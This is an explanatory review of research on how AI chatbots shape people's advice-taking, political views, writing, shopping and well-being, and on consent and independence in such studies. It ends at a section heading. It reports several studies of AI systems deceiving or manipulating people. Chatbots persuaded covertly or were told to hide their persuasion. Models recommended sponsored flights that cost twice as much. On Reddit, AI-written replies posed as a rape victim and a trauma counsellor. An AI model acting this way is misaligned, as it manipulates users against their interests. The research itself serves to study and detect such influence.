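In a UK AI Security Institute trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK adults talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most participants to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group to discuss hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Even when the advice was high-stakes, over 60% said they had followed it.

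The 16-point gap does not show how much the advice changed behaviour, because the two groups received advice about different things. A person whom GPT-4o told to see a doctor may also have been about to book an appointment anyway, and participants reported on their own actions. A comparison within the first group is more informative because the topics were the same. In that group, 77.7% of participants followed the advice when GPT-4o had personal details about them, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The interval for this difference runs from almost zero to 8 points.

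Researchers could isolate the influence of a chatbot's advice by randomizing its content. For example, the chatbot could suggest more exercise to half of the users who sleep badly and a fixed bedtime to the other half. The researchers could then compare how many people in each half exercised more and how many kept a fixed bedtime.

Discussing a problem left people feeling slightly worse than discussing hobbies, but this difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The trial provides little evidence about the effects of bad advice, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them.

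A chatbot's advice does not always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Neither AI nor human advice changed their behaviour. The chatbot had no instruction to favour giving or keeping the money. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems try to raise money for Save the Children. The systems were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers. The two experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that a chatbot's goal strongly affects its influence on behaviour.

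### Political opinions and actions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on political persuasion. In them, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to provide plenty of information moved them by 10.6. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

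The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80% to 60% when it had to include many facts. A change of mind that rests on false claims is suspect whichever way it goes, so researchers can classify some shifts without deciding which opinion is right.

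Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections. In the United States, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at 2 to 3 points out of 100, about a third of which remained a month later, though Science News reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved people about 10 points towards a candidate they had opposed. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025).

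Rating an opinion on a scale is different from acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), participants could sign a real petition with their name and email address. A short conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The instructions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. This is weak evidence that effects on opinions don't predict effects on signing, since the eight strategies in the second experiment all raised signing by similar amounts, between 16 and 24 points. But it is a good reason to measure actions directly. The extra signatures also came mostly from people who already supported the cause, so a study of opinions alone could have missed much of the effect.

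### Writing assistants

A writing assistant can influence people without arguing with them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some participants had an assistant that suggested text favouring one side. These participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023), and their answers to a later survey also moved towards the assistant's side.

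*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports a similar shift in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Few users realise that such a tool is steering them, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

These results make it harder to rely on asking people whether they stand by their views. Participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. They could agree with every sentence and still end up with a one-sided essay. A fair test would show people the arguments the assistant left out before asking them again.

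### Shopping and sponsored answers

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). The paper also describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, even though their instructions only mildly encouraged it.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested whether such nudges work on buyers. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book and made a random fifth of the books "sponsored", so the sponsored books were no better or worse on average than the rest.

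| How the shop promoted sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| A chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% |
| A chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% |

Only 22.3% of people in the third group noticed any bias, and the label made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

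The experiment also tested whether people stood by their choices. Participants could keep their book or take $1 instead, and they chose again after learning which books were sponsored. About a third kept the book at first, whether or not a chatbot had tried to persuade them. After the disclosure, this share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three persuasion groups and by 1.2 points in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely sustained their choices. But a 5-point fall from about 35% means that roughly one in seven people who had kept their book changed their minds. Most people in every group also preferred $1 to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so they probably cared little about which book they had chosen.

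### From paid sessions to ordinary use

In all the experiments so far, researchers paid or recruited people to have a particular conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to everyday life. They built a chatbot platform, had people use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

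Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 SD, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.07. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. Part of this gap comes from timing, since the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. If about 40% of that effect lasted a month, as in the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o, it would still be 0.14 SD, four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

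The main obstacle was that basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. A passing mention had a much weaker effect than a full discussion. Hidden persuasion also made people slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

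Survey experiments can therefore overstate effects in daily life, because they ensure that the conversation happens and that people pay attention, and they usually measure opinions before participants see competing messages. They can also understate these effects, because participants talk once to an unfamiliar chatbot, while one they use in daily life may have their history and return to a subject for months. Velez and colleagues tried to include these advantages of a familiar chatbot and still found a small effect, but their participants knew they were in a study, and the instruction to the chatbot was deliberately restrained.

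The result may not carry over to shopping. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which users asked for a voting recommendation in only about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. Someone who asks a chatbot which headphones to buy has already raised the subject and wants a recommendation, so the obstacle that weakened political persuasion is mostly absent.

Evidence from real shoppers is harder to interpret. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) linked volunteers' web browsing to their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. After a chatbot recommended a brand that users had not recently looked at, 7.2% of them searched for it within a week, compared with 2.9% in similar periods before the conversation. The share who visited the brand's pages at retailers rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. Brands of the same kind that the chatbot had not named hardly gained.

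This makes it unlikely that people were just in the mood to shop. But nobody randomized the recommendations, and a person who had just heard about a brand from a friend might have asked about it and then searched for it whatever the chatbot recommended. Iannelli and Ai also work for a company that sells such analyses, do not report the number of users, and could not see purchases. Chat logs alone provide even less evidence. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, found 67 conversations about a purchase, and the user wrote more about it after the chatbot's advice in only 18 of them.

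Randomized tests on real shoppers are feasible. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a series of these tests that an online retailer ran on its live platform, including a 44,614-person test of a customer service chatbot.

| Study | Setting | Randomized? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Recruited session, with a follow-up weeks later | Yes | Self-reported actions and well-being |
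| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | Paid survey session | Yes | Opinions |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | Paid survey session | Yes | Opinions, signatures and donations |
| Salvi and colleagues | Paid session | Yes | Choice of a book |
| Greubel and colleagues | Online experiment | Yes | Choice of a virtual fund |
| Velez and colleagues | Everyday use of a study chatbot, with payment | Yes | Opinions |
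| Iannelli and Ai | Ordinary use | No | Searches and website visits |
| *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* | Ordinary use of a shopping platform | Yes | Sales |

### A test of which option comes first

A company could measure its assistant's influence on purchases without giving anyone bad advice. Suppose two kettles, A and B, cost the same and independent testers rate them equally good. When a user asks for a kettle, the assistant recommends both in identical terms. Only the order varies, and it is chosen at random for each user and stays the same if they ask again.

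The company asks users for permission to link their purchases before it assigns the order, so the order can't affect who agrees. A retailer then reports whether each of these users bought either kettle within 30 days. The results below are invented.

| | A listed first | B listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Users assigned | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Bought A | 1,200 (6%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Bought B | 800 (4%) | 1,000 (5%) |
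| A's share of these sales | 60% | 50% |

If the assistant had always listed A first, the company would have seen A outsell B by three to two and could not have known why. Comparing the columns shows that buyers like A somewhat better, perhaps because they know the brand, and that listing either kettle first raises the share of users who buy it by one percentage point (95% interval about 0.55 to 1.45).

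The shift in A's share of the whole market is

(effect of being first × number of people who ask) / total sales

If a million people a year ask the assistant for a kettle and shops sell 5 million kettles, always listing A first instead of B gives A 10,000 more sales, or 0.2 percentage points of the market. This assumes that people who allow the company to link their purchases respond like everyone else. It also assumes that A stays in stock. If A sells out, the order one user sees affects what another can buy, which is a form of interference.

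The real effect of listing order may be smaller. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot merely listed it first, compared with the 20% expected by chance. Iannelli and Ai found no reliable sign that brands mentioned earlier gained more. When about 5% of users buy each kettle, detecting an effect of one percentage point takes about 8,200 users per group, and detecting an effect of half a point takes about 31,000.

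The company could also tell a random sample of buyers that the kettles were listed in random order and offer them a free exchange. Few should want one, because the kettles are equally good. If the assistant later started listing a worse kettle first because its maker had paid, the company could repeat the offer with an honest comparison of the two. A rise in exchanges would be evidence that the assistant was leading people to choices they would not otherwise make.

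### Why direction matters

Suppose 10 million people ask a chatbot about an election between two candidates, and it changes the vote of one in every 100. If each of these 100,000 people is equally likely to switch either way, the changes almost cancel out, and the gap between the candidates typically moves by about 600 votes. If all of them switch to the same candidate, the gap moves by 200,000 votes.

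The effect on each person is the same in both cases, and it may be that nobody in either group notices it. Friends, shop assistants and newspapers also influence people, but in different directions, so their effects partly cancel out. A single model that talks with millions of people can influence them in the same direction in every conversation.

When a chatbot steers people in opposite directions, the effects can cancel out in an election or a market, but the individuals it steered badly are still harmed. Researchers therefore need one score for influence and another for slant across the whole population. Velez and colleagues measured influence. Their chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it pushed supporters of basic income one way and opponents the other. Average support could have stayed the same even if the chatbot had been very persuasive, so they counted each change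 as positive if it went towards the side the chatbot had argued. To measure slant, researchers have to score everyone in one fixed direction, such as towards basic income or towards kettle A.

### A slant that every version shares

An ordinary A/B test can miss even a large slant, just as it can miss flattery, because the current version may already have the same slant. If both versions move users three points towards the same party, the measured difference is zero. A larger sample doesn't help, and neither does a holdout group kept on an old version that already had the slant. Comparing heavy users with light users of the same model doesn't solve the problem either, because of confounding: the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their opinions.

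Researchers need a comparison group that doesn't use the product. They could randomly assign some people to use no AI for a time, or to use another developer's model, although two models trained on similar text may share a slant.

Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could repeatedly ask a chatbot the same questions and check whether its answers change. That would catch a company that starts to favour a political party, but not a slant that has been there from the start. To detect a constant slant, auditors need a fixed standard. For example, they could check whether the assistant lists each of two equally good kettles first about half the time.

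Suppose they find that it puts A first in 80% of its answers. The experiment on order showed that being first is worth one percentage point, so A gains

(0.8 − 0.5) × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 3,000 sales a year

compared with an even split. The audit alone could not have shown whether the order mattered to buyers, and the experiment alone could not have shown which kettle the assistant usually favours.

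Political questions rarely have such a standard, because people disagree about what a balanced answer would be. Auditors can still pose matched questions, such as asking for the best case for each side of a proposal, and compare the length, accuracy and warmth of the replies. They can publish the differences without deciding how large a difference is fair.

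## Obtaining consent and protecting participants

Auditors can question a chatbot without involving its users. Most other ways of looking for diffuse harm involve reading what people wrote or changing what they receive, so researchers have to decide what consent they need.

The weakest form of consent is accepting *terms of service* that mention research. Few people read them, and anyone who refuses can't use the product. With a *general opt-in*, the company separately asks users whether they will join studies of a certain kind, such as comparisons of chatbot personalities, and people who decline can still use the product. *Specific informed consent* covers a single study. Participants learn what will happen, what the risks are, who will see their data and how to leave.

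### Whom the rules bind

The main US regulation on research with human subjects, the *Common Rule*, covers studies that federal agencies conduct or fund, and many universities apply it more widely. Researchers normally need informed consent and the approval of an *institutional review board*, a committee that weighs the risks to participants. The board can waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

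The Common Rule mostly does not cover private companies that pay for their own studies. Verma (2014), in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, confirmed that it did not bind Facebook when the company experimented on its users. University researchers who work through a platform may not need consent either. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* describes a test of vaccination advertisements on Meta's platform. The University of Texas at Austin's review board did not require consent because the researchers saw only totals. Limiting researchers to totals protects privacy, but it would not protect people from a harmful chatbot, since the danger comes from the conversations themselves.

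European data protection law applies to companies and universities, including foreign companies that serve people in Europe. It gives extra protection to information about health, sex life, religion and political opinions, all of which people discuss with chatbots. An organisation that wants to analyse such information needs the person's explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as scientific research with safeguards. Accepting general terms of use does not count as explicit consent. If the analysis is likely to pose high risks, the organisation must assess them before it starts.

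Britain has kept very similar rules. ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026) reports that the British regulator fined Reddit almost £14.5 million in February 2026 because the company had no robust age check and had not assessed the risks to children before 2025. These laws govern what an organisation does with data, so they are a poor substitute for an ethics committee that asks whether an experiment could hurt someone.

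### Facebook's altered feeds

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, who published the results in 2014, ran two parallel experiments. One hid posts with positive words, and the other hid posts with negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. A program then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

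| Posts hidden | Positive words, as a share of all words written | Negative words, as a share of all words written |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points | +0.04 points |
| Negative | +0.06 points | −0.07 points |

The largest of these effects was 0.02 SD, or one fewer positive word every five or six weeks at the rate people were posting. The paper concludes that emotions spread through the network, but people may match the tone of their feed without feeling any different.

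Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* attributes the outrage over Facebook's experiment to complaints that users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that the study had no meaningful outside ethics review. The paper reporting the experiment treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review rules did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. This justification is weak, since the paper credits both Cornell researchers with helping to design the experiment. Verma, the editor of the journal that published the paper, let it stand but expressed concern that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and opting out.

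The study's aim was reasonable. In a statement quoted in The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014), Kramer said the team wanted to investigate the worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. That would be a diffuse harm, and Facebook was well placed to look for it. The tiny effect does not settle whether the method was acceptable, because nobody knew its size in advance. Facebook drew participants from everyone who viewed the site in English, and they probably included teenagers and people with depression.

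### AI-written arguments on Reddit

Members of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on the forum without telling its members, its moderators or Reddit.

The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) covers 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply.

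| Reply | What the AI worked from | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post alone | 17% |
| Personalised | The post and a profile of its author | 18% |
| Community style | The post, using a model trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human replies, for comparison | | 3% |

To personalise replies, another model guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. This intrusion brought no clear gain over the generic replies.

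The researchers did not randomize whether a person or an AI answered a post, which weakens the comparison with human replies. They also excluded posts that were later deleted, leaving only 478. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The results can't show how much of the persuasion came from invented experience rather than argument.

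404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that an ethics committee called the plan for the Reddit experiment "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it. Their instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The university later argued that it was not responsible because the lead researcher had left before the study began, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

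When the moderators told the forum's members about the study in April 2025, the researchers apologised for breaking the rules but defended the study as too important not to run. The university formally warned the lead researcher but called the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the findings. After Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, the researchers decided not to publish and took the draft offline. The ethics committee promised stricter reviews and said it would consult online communities before future experiments.

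The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Telling people which replies came from an AI would have changed their reactions. But Velez and colleagues studied hidden persuasion among people who knew they had joined a study, and the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on members. Neither method fully reproduces a live debate. Even so, the researchers could have consulted the moderators first, since they had worked with other research teams.

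In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst explains when researchers may go without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth it. Researchers must tell participants as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. They also need permission from whoever looks after the community. Hurst thinks posing as a trauma therapist probably made the Zurich study too risky to qualify, though she admits she might not have foreseen that risk as a reviewer.

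### Untested changes are experiments too

Companies often change their products without asking users. A chatbot developer that gives a new version to every user exposes all of them to unknown effects and learns less than if it had kept some users on the old version. On this view, an A/B test is the more responsible choice.

*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of Pearson Education, which drew criticism for randomly showing encouraging messages to students at some schools and not others. Probably nobody would have objected if Pearson had shown the messages to everyone, yet the test found that students who didn't see them attempted more problems.

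Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people to see how common this reaction is. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to remind doctors of safety precautions. They rated how appropriate each option was on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 3.9 to printing the precautions on badges, 4.4 to putting them on posters, and 2.7 to an experiment comparing the two. In the four studies where the researchers analysed written comments, 18% of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told those affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a decision-maker imposing one of the policies.

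Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, reply that people may object to the policies being tested rather than to the experiment. For example, if 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, 60% will object to a test that serves one or the other at random. Dietvorst and colleagues re-analysed seven of the scenarios and found that people rated the experiment no worse than their less-liked policy. But each participant had rated only one option, so this comparison was an estimate made by pairing answers from different people.

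In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) therefore asked 1,955 people to rate each of the two policies and the experiment comparing them. About 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy, which the dessert example can't explain, but 37% ranked the experiment as the best of the three. Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the original effect but did not find it consistently in six altered versions. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) argue that these versions changed too many things at once to show why.

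Some people evidently dislike experiments in themselves, while many others welcome them. A company could reasonably respond by explaining openly why it tests its products, rather than testing less or testing in secret.

The argument for testing applies only when either version would be acceptable for everyone and neither is known to be worse. It can justify giving a warmer chatbot to half of all users if the company would otherwise give it to all of them. Inventing a rape victim to win arguments would be unacceptable as a general practice, so the argument can't justify the Zurich experiment. It also doesn't cover a chatbot that researchers have deliberately made more addictive. Even when the argument applies, it covers only the change to the product. If the company also wants to ask users about loneliness and link their answers to their chats, it needs their agreement, because it is collecting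 new and sensitive information.

### What consent costs a study

People who agree to a study may respond differently from those who refuse. Suppose that 20% of users agree, and that a new chatbot raises their loneliness by 0.02 SD but raises everyone else's by 0.07 SD. A perfectly run trial of the volunteers finds 0.02 SD, while the average effect on all users is

0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.07 = 0.06 SD

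As with dropout, recruiting more people does not remove this bias. The company can give more weight to volunteers who resemble the users who refused, but it can compare them only on characteristics it has recorded, such as age and past use.

Knowing a study's purpose can also change participants' behaviour. Someone who has joined a "study of chatbot addiction" may cut down, or watch for symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes an experiment on whether fact-checking makes politicians more truthful, with a design that can measure this effect. Some legislators received a letter warning that fact-checkers could expose false statements, some received a letter saying only that a study of accuracy was under way, and some received no letter. A difference between the last two groups would show the effect of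 knowing they were being studied. A chatbot company could make the same comparison using measures it already records, such as daily use.

Researchers can describe a study truthfully but broadly, for instance as research on "how people use chatbots and how they feel". According to Swissinfo, the misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene accept that a study's exact purpose sometimes has to be disguised, but insist that participants should still know they are in a study and agree to the use of their data.

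| Approach | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad consent in advance to a type of study | Repeated comparisons of acceptable versions | Volunteers may be unusual, and may forget that they agreed |
| Specific consent that leaves out the exact hypothesis | Trials that ask about loneliness or dependence | Participants still know that someone is watching |
| Explanation afterwards, with a chance to withdraw data | Low-risk studies that advance notice would spoil | It can't undo an effect, and may not reach people who have left |

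For the company with the warmer chatbot, combining general and specific consent would work best. It could invite all users to join a research panel, remind members of their membership once a year, and let them leave with one click. It would ask for specific consent before any survey about their mental state and explain the study's full purpose when it ends. If people then withdraw their data, the company should report how many did so in each group, as it would for dropout.

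Reading public posts raises a milder version of the same problem. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors had ethical approval but retracted it because it had distressed the online community they studied. It also cites a review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or anything similar. Researchers who study forums for grieving chatbot users should at least avoid quotations that readers could trace to a person with a search engine.

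### Safeguards in a dependence trial

A trial of emotional dependence may cause the harm it measures, so consent alone is not enough. The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute is a useful model. Both institutions reviewed it, and all participants were adults who gave informed consent. In every conversation, they could press a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. They also received educational material each week and, when the trial ended, an explanation of the study's aims and advice on relationships with AI.

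Participants used the button only for technical problems, and 93.2% agreed that they had enjoyed the study. These results are encouraging, but the button only helps if people recognise that something is wrong, and someone becoming dependent may feel that everything is going well. Researchers therefore need to check for harm themselves.

Screening is the first step in protecting participants. Kirk and colleagues measured depression and anxiety before the conversations began, and a similar questionnaire could identify people at high risk. Excluding them makes the trial safer, but researchers then learn nothing about the users people worry about most. One solution is to start with lower-risk adults and, if the first results are reassuring, admit others under a clinician's supervision.

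Researchers should monitor participants' answers as they arrive. If a participant's weekly answers show a sharp rise in separation distress, or the participant reports lost sleep or missed work, a team member could call them. Someone outside the team should also compare the groups during the trial, since researchers who hope for a result may be slow to stop the trial.

Stopping rules should cover both individuals and the whole trial. A participant who develops suicidal thoughts should leave the assigned condition and get help at once, but can still answer surveys if they wish. The whole trial might stop if the first six serious events all occur among users of the warmer chatbot. With groups of equal size and no real effect, this would happen by chance only once in 64 trials. A large bonus for finishing reduces dropout but gives a distressed person a reason to stay, so it is safer to pay participants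 for each completed week and for any surveys they answer after stopping.

Help matters when a trial ends because participants lose something they may have come to want. Researchers can announce the end date at the start, reduce the sessions gradually and check on everyone a few weeks later. People in a deactivation study should likewise be able to start using their chatbot again whenever they need to.

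Minors need a parent's permission to take part and should also agree for themselves. A teenager who confides in a chatbot about problems at home may not want a parent to know, so the researchers must explain beforehand what they will keep private and when they would have to tell someone. It makes sense to begin by testing changes that are likely to reduce risk, such as a less flirtatious persona or a limit on late-night use, instead of assigning children to a chatbot designed to increase attachment.

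Some participants' chats will show a crisis. Before the trial starts, the researchers should decide who will read flagged messages, how quickly, and what that person may do. Automatic labels for rare events are often wrong, so a flag should first trigger an offer of support in the chat and a prompt review by a trained person. Staff should call emergency services only when someone is in immediate danger. The same help must be available in every group, even if it makes the effect under study harder to detect.

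The duty to help participants at risk conflicts with privacy. Researchers who see only anonymous totals can't contact anyone, so the company has to be able to respond. With donated chat histories, a crisis may be months old when researchers read about it, but the person may still be at risk, so the consent form should ask whether and how researchers may get in touch. The form should also explain the limits of monitoring. For example, if nobody reads messages at weekends, participants need to know that before they write something believing that someone will see it right away.

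## Deciding who runs the studies and who gets the data

The company that runs a chatbot holds the accounts and logs, and only it can randomize ordinary users. It is therefore best placed to find a diffuse harm, but it has the most to lose from finding one. Other organisations, which have less to lose, also have less access to the data.

| Who runs the study | What they can see | What could bias them |
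|---|---|---|
| Company staff | Every conversation, version and A/B test | Their employer chooses the questions and can stop or withhold a study |
| Company and university staff together | Whatever the company agrees to share | The company still shapes the agenda, and the academics may want to be invited back |
| Independent academics | Volunteers, donated chats and public posts | Volunteers may be unusual, and journals like striking results |
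| Government institutes | Their own trials, plus anything companies share voluntarily | Political priorities, and fear of losing the companies' cooperation |
| Auditors and regulators with legal powers | Internal records that they know to ask for | Auditors may depend on the company for fees, and regulators on its explanations |

Company staff sometimes publish unwelcome findings. Anthropic researchers helped produce the figures on Claude distorting users' beliefs, and OpenAI staff co-authored the MIT trial that linked heavy use to loneliness. But readers can't know what else a company has found and not published.

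### Project Mercury

Meta started an internal study called Project Mercury in 2019. It was meant to explore how the company's apps affected polarisation, news habits, well-being and everyday social contact, according to Morris's *Allegations against Meta*. Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to learn what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, these people "reported lower feelings of depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison", according to internal documents quoted in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

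The documents emerged in November 2025 through a lawsuit by US school districts against Meta and other social media companies. The districts allege that Meta called off further work instead of publishing the result, and internally dismissed the findings as tainted by media coverage (The Jakarta Post, 2025). One employee privately insisted that the evidence was valid, according to HackerNoon.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, gave a different account, which LegalReader quotes. He said the study was a pilot for a larger project. People who believe Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better without it just because they expect to. Stone said the pilot tested whether the study's design could overcome such expectations, and that the study ended because the design could not.

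The objection is serious, and it also applies to the study by Zhao and colleagues, whose participants knew they had given up AI for two weeks. But Zhao and colleagues published their result and discussed the weakness, so readers could judge for themselves. Meta could have done the same, or run a better study.

Nobody outside Meta can tell whether the company would have stopped the project if people had felt worse without Facebook. The team could have settled this by preregistering how it would measure participants' expectations and what result would end the project. For instance, it could have asked participants beforehand whether they expected to feel better, then checked whether only those people improved.

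Withholding results can mislead readers even if every published study is honest. Suppose that many companies test products that each raise loneliness by 0.05 SD, with 800 people per group. The standard error of each estimate is also 0.05 SD, so about 16% of the studies will show a fall in loneliness by chance. If companies publish only those studies, the average published result will be a fall of about 0.03 SD, and harmful products will appear slightly beneficial.

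### The 2020 election studies

Meta gave outsiders much more say in its studies of Facebook, Instagram and the 2020 US election. Its researchers worked with 17 academics, who had agreed at the start to publish whatever they found without interference, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) adds that the company did not pay the academics. Dartmouth's list of the papers links to preregistered plans, data and code.

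Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project throughout. According to an interview in Tech Policy Press, he judged the studies rigorous, transparent and trustworthy, but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and said it was not a model for future collaborations. Meta largely kept its promises, according to the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape political views*, but Wagner was concerned that the company had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers". Only Meta's staff handled users' raw data, and academics can't easily request records they don't know exist.

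The right to publish also didn't give the academics control over how Meta presented their work. In the first experiments, changing people's feeds for a few months did not reduce polarisation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the studies added to evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press reported that some of the academics disagreed with this reading. They had good reason to, because an experiment that changes feeds for a few months can't undo or measure the effects that years of use may have had.

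Researchers later disputed one of these experiments, which compared Facebook's usual algorithm with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The experiment's finding, published in *Science*, that Facebook's algorithms were not major drivers of misinformation during the election was a surprise, according to NYU. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running. These changes temporarily reduced the amount of untrustworthy news the algorithm showed.

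The invented figures below illustrate why this matters.

| | Usual algorithm | Emergency algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy posts in the algorithmic feed | 6% | 3% |
| Untrustworthy posts in the newest-first feed | 4% | 4% |
| Apparent effect of the algorithm | +2 percentage points | −1 point |

An experiment run during the emergency would correctly show that the algorithm reduced misinformation, but anyone who applied this result to ordinary months would get the direction of the effect wrong. *Science* did not retract the paper, and random assignment still made the two groups comparable. The criticism limits what can be concluded from the result about Facebook's normal feed.

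A chatbot trial could go wrong in the same way. If a company tightened its safety filters for everyone halfway through, a warmer version might look harmless only because of the filters. The research agreement should therefore require the company to report every change that could affect participants, including temporary ones.

Munger, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, argues more broadly that platforms change too fast for anyone to repeat such studies, so regulators should compel companies to measure and disclose their own effects. Chatbots change at least as fast, which strengthens the argument. But a company that measures its own effects still has the incentives present in Project Mercury, so someone outside the company needs to check what it discloses.

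### What European law opens up

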